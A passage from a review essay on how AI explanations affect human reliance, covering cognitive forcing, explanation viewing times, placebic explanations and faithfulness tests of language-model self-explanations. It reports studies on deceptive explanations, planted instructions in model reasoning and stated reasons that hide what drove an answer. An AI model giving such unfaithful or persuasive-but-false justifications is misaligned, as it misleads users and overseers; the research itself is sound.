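Delaying the advice reduced reliance on wrong advice but made the system less pleasant to use. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), and trusted and liked them slightly less, though the differences in trust and liking were not significant. Correlations give better evidence of a trade-off, since people who trusted or liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong. This does not show that liking the AI caused their mistakes, because noticing an error, such as the AI missing the rice on a plate, is a good reason to trust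 it less.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing would mainly help people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy mental effort. Whether it did depended on the difficulty of the task. When the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to replace, from 8 to 29 per cent correct for people high in this trait and from 9 to 26 per cent for the others. Getting the whole answer right also required choosing the best replacement. On this harder task, people high in the trait improved from 2 to 11 per cent, while the others' improvement, from 3 to 6 per cent, was not significant.

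Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. It also cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone.

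Together, these results suggest why forcing people to pause worked with meals. A pause gives people time to think, which helps only if thinking can expose the error. A missing ingredient is easy to spot in a photograph, but nothing in a patient's file will quickly show whether he will become violent.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies cognitive forcing to plans that an AI proposes in a writing task. It warns that too much friction can increase mental load and reduce performance and trust. Its summary of the earlier work misleadingly attributes the reduction in overreliance to asking people why the AI might be wrong. None of the designs that Buçinca and colleagues reported asked this question.

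### How long people look at an explanation

All these designs assume that people read the explanation once it appears. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) made the same assumption in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and found that it was often wrong. They had set out to study trust and examined viewing times only after their data surprised them, so this analysis is exploratory.

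The analysis covers 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they looked at data such as grades and tuition debt and made a first prediction. They then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final prediction. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Depending on the group, people saw either no explanation or one that showed which data had influenced the suggestion, as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

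People took a median of 5.9 seconds between seeing the suggestion and making their final choice. In 45 per cent of cases, they took less than five seconds. They spent about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Compared with no explanation, highlights almost doubled the time, bar charts roughly tripled it and text quadrupled it. Much of the extra time with text was probably spent reading it.

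Spillner and colleagues also tested whether people read the explanations by hiding an instruction in one of them to choose the option that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who received it, 87 per cent failed the test. However, the student in question was the easiest of the set, and the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. The test therefore shows that people skip explanations of advice they already agree with. It is much weaker evidence about whether they read explanations of advice that surprises them.

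Technicians who used an AI to classify sleep recordings described similar behaviour in *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*. When the AI agreed with them, they checked that it had marked the regions they considered important and moved on. When it disagreed, at least one technician used the explanation to re-examine the recording before deciding whether to overrule the AI.

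This is a reason for a system to explain itself only when it disagrees with the person's first answer, if it knows that answer. She would then have less to read when they agree. But the system would also give no explanation when both had made the same mistake. An explanation could expose that mistake, although people would probably skim it.

Reading more did not reliably lead to better judgment. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent on first choices to 72.3 per cent on final ones. Following the AI every time would have given 73.3 per cent, so letting people make the final choice did not improve on the AI's accuracy on average.

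The difference between agreement and appropriate reliance was clearest with text explanations. People with no experience of AI who read them switched 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong. They readily changed their minds, but the explanations barely helped them tell good advice from bad. Experienced people who read text explanations switched 51 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong.

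Comparisons between formats need some caution. The groups that saw highlights or no explanation took part in a first round, in which the researchers scripted the AI's suggestions. The groups that saw text or bar charts took part in a second round, in which a real model of the same accuracy made the suggestions. The two AIs may have been wrong about different students, which could account for some of the difference in switching.

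The results also suggest a drawback to making people decide first. The longer someone had spent on her first choice, the less likely she was to change it. Spillner and colleagues therefore ask whether deciding first makes people reject good advice as well as bad. They cite one earlier experiment in which deciding first made people less likely to agree with an AI, and another in which it improved the joint performance of people and AI. Both findings could be true, since agreeing with the AI less often improves decisions when people have been agreeing with it too often.

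### Always, when unsure or on request

A system can also save people reading time by explaining only when it is unsure. Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, tested this on a simulated smartwatch, whose screen is too small for a long explanation. Forty-four people watched videos filmed from the wearer's point of view and imagined they were wearing the watch. After each video, the watch recommended an action, such as opening a running playlist, and they accepted or dismissed it.

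Each participant tried four versions of the watch. One gave no explanations, one always showed an explanation in ordinary text, and one always showed a short structured explanation listing the wearer's activity, location, goal and an object in view. The fourth, adaptive version showed the structured explanation automatically when the system's confidence was low and otherwise hid it behind a button.

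This trigger needs a usable measure of confidence. The language model's stated confidence did not correlate significantly with human judgments of whether the recommendation was right. The researchers therefore generated the recommendation several more times and lowered the stated confidence if the answers differed. In a check on 27 videos, the adjusted score correlated moderately with the human judgments (0.56).

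People were less satisfied with the adaptive version's recommendations than when the structured explanation was always there, and no more satisfied than with no explanation at all. The adaptive version didn't save time either. Some people liked the control it gave them, but pressing a button on a tiny screen was extra work. People understood the AI about equally well with all three kinds of explanation.

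People accepted about six percentage points more recommendations when the structured explanation was always visible than when it was adaptive. It is unclear whether this is an advantage, because the measure counts good and bad recommendations alike. The system had little confidence in half of the recommendations, and human coders had rated such recommendations as much less likely to be right. If the extra acceptances were mostly of low-confidence recommendations, the always-visible explanation increased overreliance. If they were mostly of high-confidence ones, the adaptive version had hidden explanations that would have helped people accept good advice.

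People will click when they expect to learn something. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. Of these people, 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim they assessed, and only three never opened any. The task encouraged this, since people had up to five minutes per claim and their aim was to check a fact, unlike someone who glances at a watch while running.

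In the same experiment, some people saw only the AI's verdict and a confidence score, while others also received a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. People found both kinds of explanation more helpful than the verdict and score alone, but neither kind significantly changed how often they followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

People also seem to want more explanation when a system falls short of their expectations. TUN's *When Do We Want AI to Explain Itself?*, a news report, describes an experiment with a dating site that promised five matches. When the site delivered five, people trusted it and felt little need to know how it worked. When it delivered more, a brief explanation was enough to increase their trust. When it delivered fewer, they wanted more detail. Giving explanations on request suits a dating site because users can easily see that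 they got too few matches, but people may not notice a wrong medical diagnosis.

### When a diagnosis changes

In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) followed a case over time in which an AI's initial advice was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. Eighty students played patients who consulted a simulated AI called MediBot over six imaginary weeks. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause of their symptoms. The recommended diet seemed to work briefly, but then the symptoms got worse. MediBot eventually ordered more tests and changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease.

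One group received no explanations. Another received an explanation every week, with a chart of how likely each disease was. A third received only a tutorial at the start. The tutorial included a warning that MediBot begins with the most likely disease and can therefore be wrong, along with an example.

The weekly explanations had their greatest effect around the change of diagnosis, when they largely prevented the fall in satisfaction seen in the other groups. The tutorial did not prevent this fall, even though it had described this kind of event. It did improve people's understanding of MediBot's method when they looked back at the end. Alam and Mueller write that it helped more than the weekly explanations on two questions, but their printed comparisons show no significant difference ($p = 0.45$ and $p = 0.83$).

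A second experiment, with 113 other students and a similar case, tested different kinds of weekly explanation. Text combined with charts or examples increased satisfaction and trust while the diagnosis was in doubt, but made almost no difference before or after. Text alone was no better than no explanation. In the first experiment, the effect on trust was not significantly greater during those critical weeks, so the evidence on trust comes mainly from the second.

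The finding that trust and satisfaction depended on the stage of the diagnosis comes from students playing patients. Readers can easily mistake it for one about physicians, because Mueller and colleagues summarise it in the same sentence as an earlier result from interviews with physicians about how they talk to patients. Those interviews found that physicians give different explanations at different points in a diagnosis.

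Alam and Mueller conclude that developers should focus on explaining when a diagnosis is changing or may be wrong, and not burden patients with explanations at other times. They point out that real patients might otherwise abandon the system, ignore its recommendations or seek a second opinion. But the explanations raised trust while MediBot was still treating the wrong disease, and a second opinion might have led to a gluten test sooner. The students could not seek a second opinion, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra trust would have helped a real patient or delayed her recovery.

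## Forms of justification and their tested effects on people

MediBot delivered its reasons as text and charts beside each diagnosis. This is the easiest way to attach a justification to an output because it requires no changes to the process that produced the output, but the justification may not reflect that process. In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) wrote messages that justify a chatbot's response time, and they say that the messages need not reflect the exact mechanism. One message said that the chatbot was generating an answer with its latest AI model, although the researchers had prepared the answer and added the delay themselves. The reasons and citations that language models write beside their answers are also this form of justification.

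MYCIN's chain of rules is much more closely tied to the advice, because the program prints the rules it ran. Other forms of justification refer to a norm, a rejected alternative or a stored record, and some give more detail on request.

### A robot that will not shoplift

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, describe a simulated robot that shops for its owner. It has two rules: leave the store holding as many items as possible, and never leave with an item it has not bought. In the robot's logical language, the second rule is

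$$\forall x.\ G\,\neg\big(\text{holding}(x) \land \neg\text{bought}(x) \land \text{leftStore}\big)$$

where $G$ means "now and at every later time". The store sells a pair of glasses and a watch, and the robot can afford only one of them.

Each rule has a priority and a weight. The robot never breaks a rule of higher priority to satisfy one of lower priority, even if it must break the lower one many times. Between rules $i$ and $j$ of equal priority, it prefers $k_i$ violations of the first to $k_j$ violations of the second if $k_i w_i < k_j w_j$. The rule against theft has the higher priority, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch. If both rules had the same priority and a weight of 1, the robot would have no reason to prefer leaving the watch to stealing it.

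Suppose someone asks why the robot did not leave with everything. The robot first checks that it did leave something behind, and then whether it could have done otherwise. In this case it could have, so it finds the best plan for leaving with both the glasses and the watch and compares it with the plan it followed. It first answers only that the alternative would have broken more important rules. If the person asks for more, it describes the alternative (pick up both items, pay for the watch, leave), names the rule this would have broken, and adds that stealing the glasses is worse than going without the watch.

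The robot's answers are faithful because it chose its plan by making the same comparison. The method can also show that a choice was arbitrary, as when the robot picked the glasses over the watch even though both plans scored the same. However, the method works only in a predictable store that the robot fully understands. People also have to phrase their questions in specific ways, and the robot gives explanations only when asked.

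Revealing detail in layers keeps the first answer short, which helps when time is limited. But some people will never ask a second question, and they will learn very little from the phrase "more important rules."

### A record that people can query later

A provenance record stores the data, steps and people behind an output in a form that software can search. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, builds such records from three kinds of node. Entities are things such as documents, datasets and models. Activities are processes that use or generate entities. Agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible. In this invented example, a bank rejects a loan application:

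| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it generated | Agent responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 80,000 past loans | Scoring model, version 3 | The bank's modelling team |
| Credit check | Applicant's name and address | Credit report | Credit bureau |
| Scoring | Application, credit report, scoring model | Score of 41 out of 100 | The bank's scoring software |
| Review | Application, score, lending policy | Rejection | Loan officer, acting for the bank |

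In the graph, arrows lead from each result back to its origins. When the applicant asks what information the bank used about her, software starts at the rejection and follows the arrows to the review, the score, the scoring step and the credit report. She sees that the report lists an unpaid debt belonging to someone else with the same name. One more arrow leads to the credit bureau, which she can ask to correct the error. The bank can follow the arrows the other way to find every decision that depended on a faulty report or model.

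The graph provides evidence, collected at the time, that a named officer reviewed the case and had the policy in front of her, which a letter written after a complaint can't provide. It also shows that the scoring step received the report as input, but not whether the debt caused the rejection, because a model can give an input no weight. To find out, the bank would have to run version 3 again with a corrected report. The graph also doesn't show whether the lending policy is fair.

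### Separate confidence in the decision and the explanation

A person who receives a justification also needs to know how far to rely on it. In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (2020), Elton proposes that a self-explaining system should give one confidence level for its decision and another for its explanation. His example is a system that diagnoses medical images. To use invented figures, the system might report 95 per cent confidence that a growth is malignant and 60 per cent confidence that the growth's irregular edge is the reason for its diagnosis. A doctor should then take the diagnosis seriously even if the edge looks smooth to her.

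Elton also proposes a check that the explanation is related to the decision. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For explanations $E$ and decisions $D$, it is

$$I(E;D) = \sum_{e,d} p(e,d)\,\log_2 \frac{p(e,d)}{p(e)\,p(d)}$$

Suppose the system calls half of all growths malignant. If it reports an irregular edge for exactly those growths, $I(E;D)$ is 1 bit, the maximum here. If it reports irregular edges equally often for both diagnoses, the value is 0 and the explanation is unrelated to the decision.

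The check can expose an irrelevant explanation, but it cannot prove that an explanation is faithful. If the system derived both the diagnosis and the "irregular edge" from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, the mutual information would still be 1 bit.

People respond to an AI's confidence in its decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) appears to report the same 208-person fact-checking experiment as *Show me the evidence*. People were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, but written explanations made no difference to their confidence. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies in which showing people what would have changed a model's confidence helped them understand and trust the model.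 Neither paper tested the more unusual half of Elton's proposal, a confidence level for the explanation itself.

### Expected results or evidence

The treasure-hunting experiment by Luebbers and colleagues compared justifications for the same kind of advice. The 91 participants, online workers paid five cents per treasure, played two rounds of 60 turns in a maze with 25 hidden treasures. When the drones' recommendation changed enough to trigger a justification, the old path appeared in grey beside the new one, so every justification compared the advice with a rejected alternative.

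Two groups read a sentence about the expected results of each path, either the total number of treasures they would find or the number of moves to the next one. Two other groups saw the evidence, a map that alternated between the old and new chances of finding treasure, either across the whole maze or only at the two destinations. A fifth group received no justifications.

| | Expected results | Evidence | None |
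| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| The same, on turns that triggered a justification | 56% | 45% | 49% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Seconds per move, on turns that triggered a justification | 1.70 | 2.93 | 1.85 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

People who read the expected results followed the advice significantly more often and found significantly more treasures than people who saw the evidence or got no justification. Those who saw the evidence also took longer over each move than those who read the expected results. Compared with no justification, evidence made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice or how many treasures they found, and only slowed them down on the turns when it appeared.

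Trust in the advice was lower among the people who followed it most than among those who saw the evidence. Luebbers and colleagues suggest that a sentence about results leaves little to question, while a map encourages people to think for themselves. The format may also have contributed, because the expected results came as a sentence and the evidence as a changing picture. A group that read the evidence as a sentence would have helped separate the effect of format from that of content.

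It is also unclear how the expected results persuaded people. Over all turns, the group with expected results followed the advice nearly 13 percentage points more often than the group without justifications. On the turns when a justification appeared, the difference was only 7 points and not significant. If a justification works when someone reads it, its effect should be largest on those turns. The justifications may have made people more willing to follow the drones in general, including on turns without one.

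### When higher compliance helps

Following the drones was a good strategy because they could detect treasure and the players could not. Across all participants, compliance and treasures found had a correlation of 0.77. The value of compliance depends on this advantage. Suppose advice is right with probability $q$, a person deciding alone is right with probability $h$, and she follows a share $c$ of the advice whether or not it is right. Her chance of being right is

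$$c\,q + (1-c)\,h$$

If a justification raises the rate at which a person follows advice, $c$, from 0.73 to 0.83, her accuracy changes by $0.10 \times (q - h)$, where $q$ is the adviser's accuracy and $h$ is her accuracy without advice. With $q = 0.8$ and $h = 0.5$, she gains 3 percentage points. If the adviser is right only 30 per cent of the time, she loses 2 points, even though the justification is just as persuasive. The formula leaves out appropriate reliance, which this experiment did not measure.

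Luebbers and colleagues accept this limit. They recommend giving expected results when the machine is more competent than the person or the person must decide quickly, and evidence when the person has expertise that the machine lacks. They also propose an augmented-reality display that would choose between the two according to the drone's confidence. But with this design, an overconfident drone would give the more persuasive justification when its advice was wrong. Luebbers and colleagues did not test people with incompetent drones.

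### Traces, justifications and strategies

Research on expert systems had already found that the content of an explanation affects whether people accept advice. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate a simulated system's conclusions. They compared three types of explanation. A trace lists the steps of the reasoning, a justification gives the rationale behind those steps, and a strategy describes the overall approach. For MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the trace would be the rule itself and the justification would be that the drug damages children's teeth. A strategy would explain why the program considers one question before another.

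Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. This result fits Swartout's view that traces leave out what people need to know. Ye and Johnson expect the result to hold in other fields where decisions matter, depend on judgment and are hard to verify. A convincing but wrong justification is also hardest to detect in those fields. The change in attitude does not show that the auditors' judgments became more accurate.

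### Explanations without content

Some of an explanation's effect may come from its mere presence. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) starts from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. For a small request, 60 per cent agreed when she gave no reason, 94 per cent when she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent when she said she had to make copies, which they already knew.

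Eiband and colleagues ran a similar study with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people received no explanations, ten received real ones, and ten received "placebic" explanations, which add no information. One placebic explanation was that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them.

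Only two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those who received placebic explanations and all ten who received real ones. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. The groups were very small, so the difference in salad choices could easily be due to chance, though the difference in stated trust is harder to attribute to chance.

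One of the placebic explanations had some content. It told people that they would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have been responding to this promise rather than to the word "because" alone.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a cleaner test, in which people judged how large a model's error was. Some read an explanation that a language model had written for that case, and others read one written for a different case. Average confidence was 3.81 without a written explanation, 3.95 with a matching one and 3.90 with a mismatched one, though the effect of the mismatched explanation was of borderline significance ($p = 0.051$). Neither kind significantly improved accuracy, so even the matching explanations mainly raised people's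 confidence.

Higher stated trust does not always change what people do. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them predictions from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Forty of them also saw a plausible reason for each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Seven of these people switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw no reasons. Those who saw reasons reported slightly more trust. Neither difference was significant, and only 31 people answered the trust questionnaire. Nobody pointed out that some reasons mentioned things the AI could not have known, such as how the singer performed.

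In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, 194 people watched videos of a chatbot. A message about its response time raised average trust from 5.58 to 6.04 out of 7 when the chatbot replied instantly, but had no significant effect when it paused first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people now expect chatbots to pause, so only the instant reply needed a justification. This resembles the finding that explanations are most useful when a machine does something unexpected.

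Vague or false reasons can also backfire. Commerford and Holman (2022) found in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* that less specific explanations led auditors to think less about the evidence and make judgments that suggested algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) reports that false explanations reduced trust when people ranked responses. People in both experiments may have had more reason or opportunity to examine the explanations than people using a mock-up of a diet app.

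Eiband and colleagues recommend that experiments include a group that receives placebic explanations, because comparing an explanation only with no explanation cannot show whether its content matters. The treasure hunt experiment had no such group. Its evidence maps partly serve this purpose, since they also interrupted people with a message but did not significantly raise compliance.

### Reasons for people affected by a decision

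The people in the experiments so far could accept or reject the advice, unlike someone whose bank has refused them a loan. Kolářová and Schmude want that person to receive normative reasons (the norms and values behind the system) because people tend to see a decision system as acting for the institution that uses it. People therefore judge the system as they would judge an official, and they rarely care exactly how an official reached a decision as long as it is defensible.

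Normative reasons also help people decide what to contest. If the applicant accepts the bank's policy but finds an error in her credit report, she can ask for a correction. If she thinks the policy itself is unfair, correcting the report won't address her complaint, and she may need a regulator or a court. Kolářová and Schmude add that having to state such reasons makes institutions consider them during design. Even when a system learns its rules from data, someone chose its target, such as minimising defaults, and that choice needs to be justified.

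Their example is an Austrian system for rating jobseekers' chances of employment, whose deployment stopped in 2020. One sample justification gives arguments for and against the view that a wrong rating could harm someone. Another lists the ethical principles the institution claimed to follow. They want justifications to invite disagreement and to suit the relationship between the institution and the reader.

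The evidence that giving people a system's reasons improves acceptance is indirect. Kolářová and Schmude cite a project in which people affected by a food-donation system helped choose its priorities, such as travel time or the income of the recipients. Participants became more willing to accept decisions that sent food elsewhere. But they had helped design the system, so they may have become more accepting because they had a say, rather than because they read its reasons.

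Arnold and colleagues make a related case for robots. If a robot with a low battery stands still because a child is blocking its charger, its behaviour looks like a fault unless the explanation includes the norm against hurting people. But their standard is stricter, because they want an accurate account of how norms guided the action. They distinguish this from a justification, which could excuse behaviour that the norms never influenced. They call it manipulative for a robot to say it is "just trying to help" if nothing in its software represents helping.

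### When a good reason hides the real one

The main objection to normative justification is that a persuasive reason can conceal the actual cause. A bank might write that it refused a loan to protect the applicant from debt she could not afford, when its model had lowered her score because of her postcode. The letter appeals to a value she shares and gives her nothing to check. A list of the model's weights that included the postcode would at least have raised her suspicion.

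Experiments support this concern. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) states its main finding in its title. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures the problem as

$$\text{False trust} = \frac{\text{answers judged correct that are wrong}}{\text{all answers judged correct}}$$

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so someone who accepts 80 answers, 20 of them wrong, has a false trust of 25 per cent. People accepted more of a language model's answers when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written after the answer. In a study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) found that one type of explanation raised the trust people reported in one of two experiments, but no type made trust more appropriate.

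Kolářová and Schmude concede that a justification can satisfy its reader without being true. They reply that people need both kinds of information, so the institution should state its norms and then supply factual records that show whether it followed them. In the loan example, the letter would cite the lending policy, and the provenance record would show which data and model the bank used. An auditor could then change the postcode and run the model again. Most applicants could not do this, which is one reason Kolářová and Schmude hold institutions mainly responsible for checking.

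Arnold and colleagues propose letting a system cite only norms that it uses to choose its actions. This works for the shopping robot, but a learned credit model may not represent responsible lending at all. The bank can then still justify its decision to use the model, as long as it does not present its own reasons as the model's.

Another reply is that a justification is harder to use as propaganda if it includes the case against the decision. In the experiment on false trust, explanations that gave points both for and against an answer produced the least false trust, while those that gave only points in favour produced a very high rate of it. But that experiment concerned factual correctness, and a bank would choose which arguments against its decision to include, so it might leave out the postcode.

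## Tests on language models that explain their own answers

Researchers test a language model's explanations by changing part of a question, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the model's stated reasons reflect what made the difference. They can do this thousands of times, whereas an applicant cannot rerun the bank's model with a different postcode.

### Reasons before or after the answer

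A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything already in front of it. The order of reasons and answer therefore limits which can influence the other. In the explain-then-predict order, the model reads a question $x$, writes an explanation $z$, and then chooses an answer $y$ with both in view:

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, z)$$

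In the predict-then-explain order, it commits to the answer first:

$$y \sim p(y \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, y)$$

Reasons a model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer, but they may still accurately describe what did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds a third arrangement, in which a model learns to produce the answer and explanation together.

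Text that comes before the answer can influence it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for 50 kinds of list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Nearly every list of scientists included Einstein. The researchers then planted an instruction in the model's reasoning to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups and political propaganda had co-opted his name. The model continued as if it had written the instruction. Across all the lists, planted sentences like this cut the share that included the expected item from over 99 per cent to 44 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, 14 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 7 per cent for Qwen3-235B.

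Writing reasons before an answer doesn't guarantee that they determined the answer. Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is prime and adds that her professor thinks it is. The model writes that 91 is odd, that its digits do not add up to a multiple of 3, and that it does not end in 0 or 5, then concludes that 91 is prime. All of these reasons are true, but 91 is 7 × 13. When she leaves out the remark about her professor, the same model tries 7 and gets the answer right. The professor's opinion made the model stop checking too early, but it does not appear in the written reasons.

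A model may also keep writing out its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer, as in research that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites. Networks built to explain themselves compute their output from the terms of the explanation, but an ordinary language model's answer doesn't have to follow from the sentences before it.

### Changing one word of the question

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested explanations by inserting a random adjective or adverb into a question. In one example, a text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building. The model, Qwen2.5-72B, must judge whether the text implies that the man is outdoors. It assigns a 99.8 per cent probability to "neutral", meaning that he may or may not be. When "greyish" is inserted before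 "building", the model assigns a 93.8 per cent probability to the man being outdoors. Its explanation is that he is sweeping the ground, which was also true before the change. The explanation fails the test because it gives no sign that "greyish" affected the answer.

The simplest score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. A model could get full marks on it by repeating the whole question every time. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count mentions of inserted words that made no difference. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 insertions change a model's answer (these numbers are invented):

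| Style of explanation | Mentions the word when it changed the answer | Mentions the word when it did not | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 20 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 0.20 |
| Detailed | 40 of 50 | 380 of 950 | 0.18 |
| Repeats the question | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | none |

The last column measures how closely mentioning a word goes with its having mattered. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of answer-changing words that the explanations mention and omit, and $c$ and $d$ are the same numbers for words without effect, the correlation is

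$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

For the brief explanations, this is $(20 \times 855 - 30 \times 95)/\sqrt{50 \times 950 \times 115 \times 885} \approx 0.20$.

The brief explanations score slightly higher, even though the detailed ones mention twice as many of the words that mattered. This is because words without effect are so common that mentioning them lowers the score a lot. Words that have an effect can be even rarer in real data. In one of the three sets of questions, only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer.

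To deal with this, Siegel and colleagues asked each instruction-following model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They plotted the two rates of mention against each other and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means the explanations carry no information about which words mattered, and 1 means they identify those words perfectly. The brief and detailed explanations in the table together give an area of about 0.74.

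The study covered 75 models and 20,000 insertions for each set of questions. Within each family of models, larger ones gave more faithful explanations. Writing the explanation before the answer typically did not improve accuracy, and it did not make explanations more faithful. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the models did not need to reason in advance because the questions were about common sense and simple relations between sentences. That seems likely, because *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. The result is good evidence against expecting explaining first to help everywhere, but it is weak evidence about long calculations that a model cannot do without writing the steps down.

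The test also has limitations. If a text already contains a sufficient reason for an answer, inserting another will change nothing, even if the model gives both equal weight. The scoring software searches only for the inserted word, so it misses synonyms and gives credit to explanations that mention the word only to say it is irrelevant.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict the model's answers in other cases. Suppose a model judges that a 45-year-old patient does not have heart disease, and its explanation gives his age as the main reason. An observer then has to guess the model's answer for a patient who is 65 but otherwise the same. With the explanation, she has a reason to expect a different answer. If the answer does change, the explanation was informative about how the model decides.

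Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a score by comparing the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, the share of the possible improvement in an observer's predictions that the explanations produce. If an observer correctly predicts 70 of 100 answers without explanations and 79 with them, the gain is $(0.79 - 0.70)/(1 - 0.70) = 0.30$, or 30 per cent. A negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

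Five language models acted as observers and predicted the answers of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Four of the observers were also among the 18. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. For most of them, Mayne and colleagues paired real records that differed in at most two features, instead of inserting odd words. Explanations improved the predictions for every model, with gains between 11 and 37 per cent. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5 to about 82 per cent.

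Part of this gain has less to do with the explanations than it seems, because without them the observers tended to overestimate how often the model's answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases, depending on the observer. Explanations cut this to 12 to 20 per cent. The two strongest observers made this mistake least and gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

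A more revealing comparison replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude listed her low salary, junior post, age and education. The next employee had been there longer and had more education. All five observers correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answer for this employee when they saw its own explanation, but predicted it wrongly when they saw Claude's.

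On average the difference was much smaller. Across the five families, a model's own explanations gave gains of 30 to 36 per cent, and other models' explanations gave 28 to 33 per cent. The advantage was statistically significant in every family, which is decent evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But a capable model that was only guessing at the reasons could provide roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain is therefore evidence that the explanations are sensible and that models decide in similar ways, rather than that a model is reporting its own process.

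The averages also hide some bad failures. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, although someone relying on its stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

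Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. They found this in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, including some that the observers would have got wrong anyway. On the moral dilemmas, the average gain was only 6 per cent, and for some small models it was clearly negative.

These results are compatible with the finding that explain-then-predict does not help. Siegel and colleagues compared one order with the other, whereas Mayne and colleagues compared explanations with no explanations and varied the order at random. Explanations can be useful in both orders without being more useful in one. The two tests also measure different things. An explanation that correctly describes the weight a model gives to age will help predict its answer for the next patient, even if the explanation misses the effect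 of a stray adjective.

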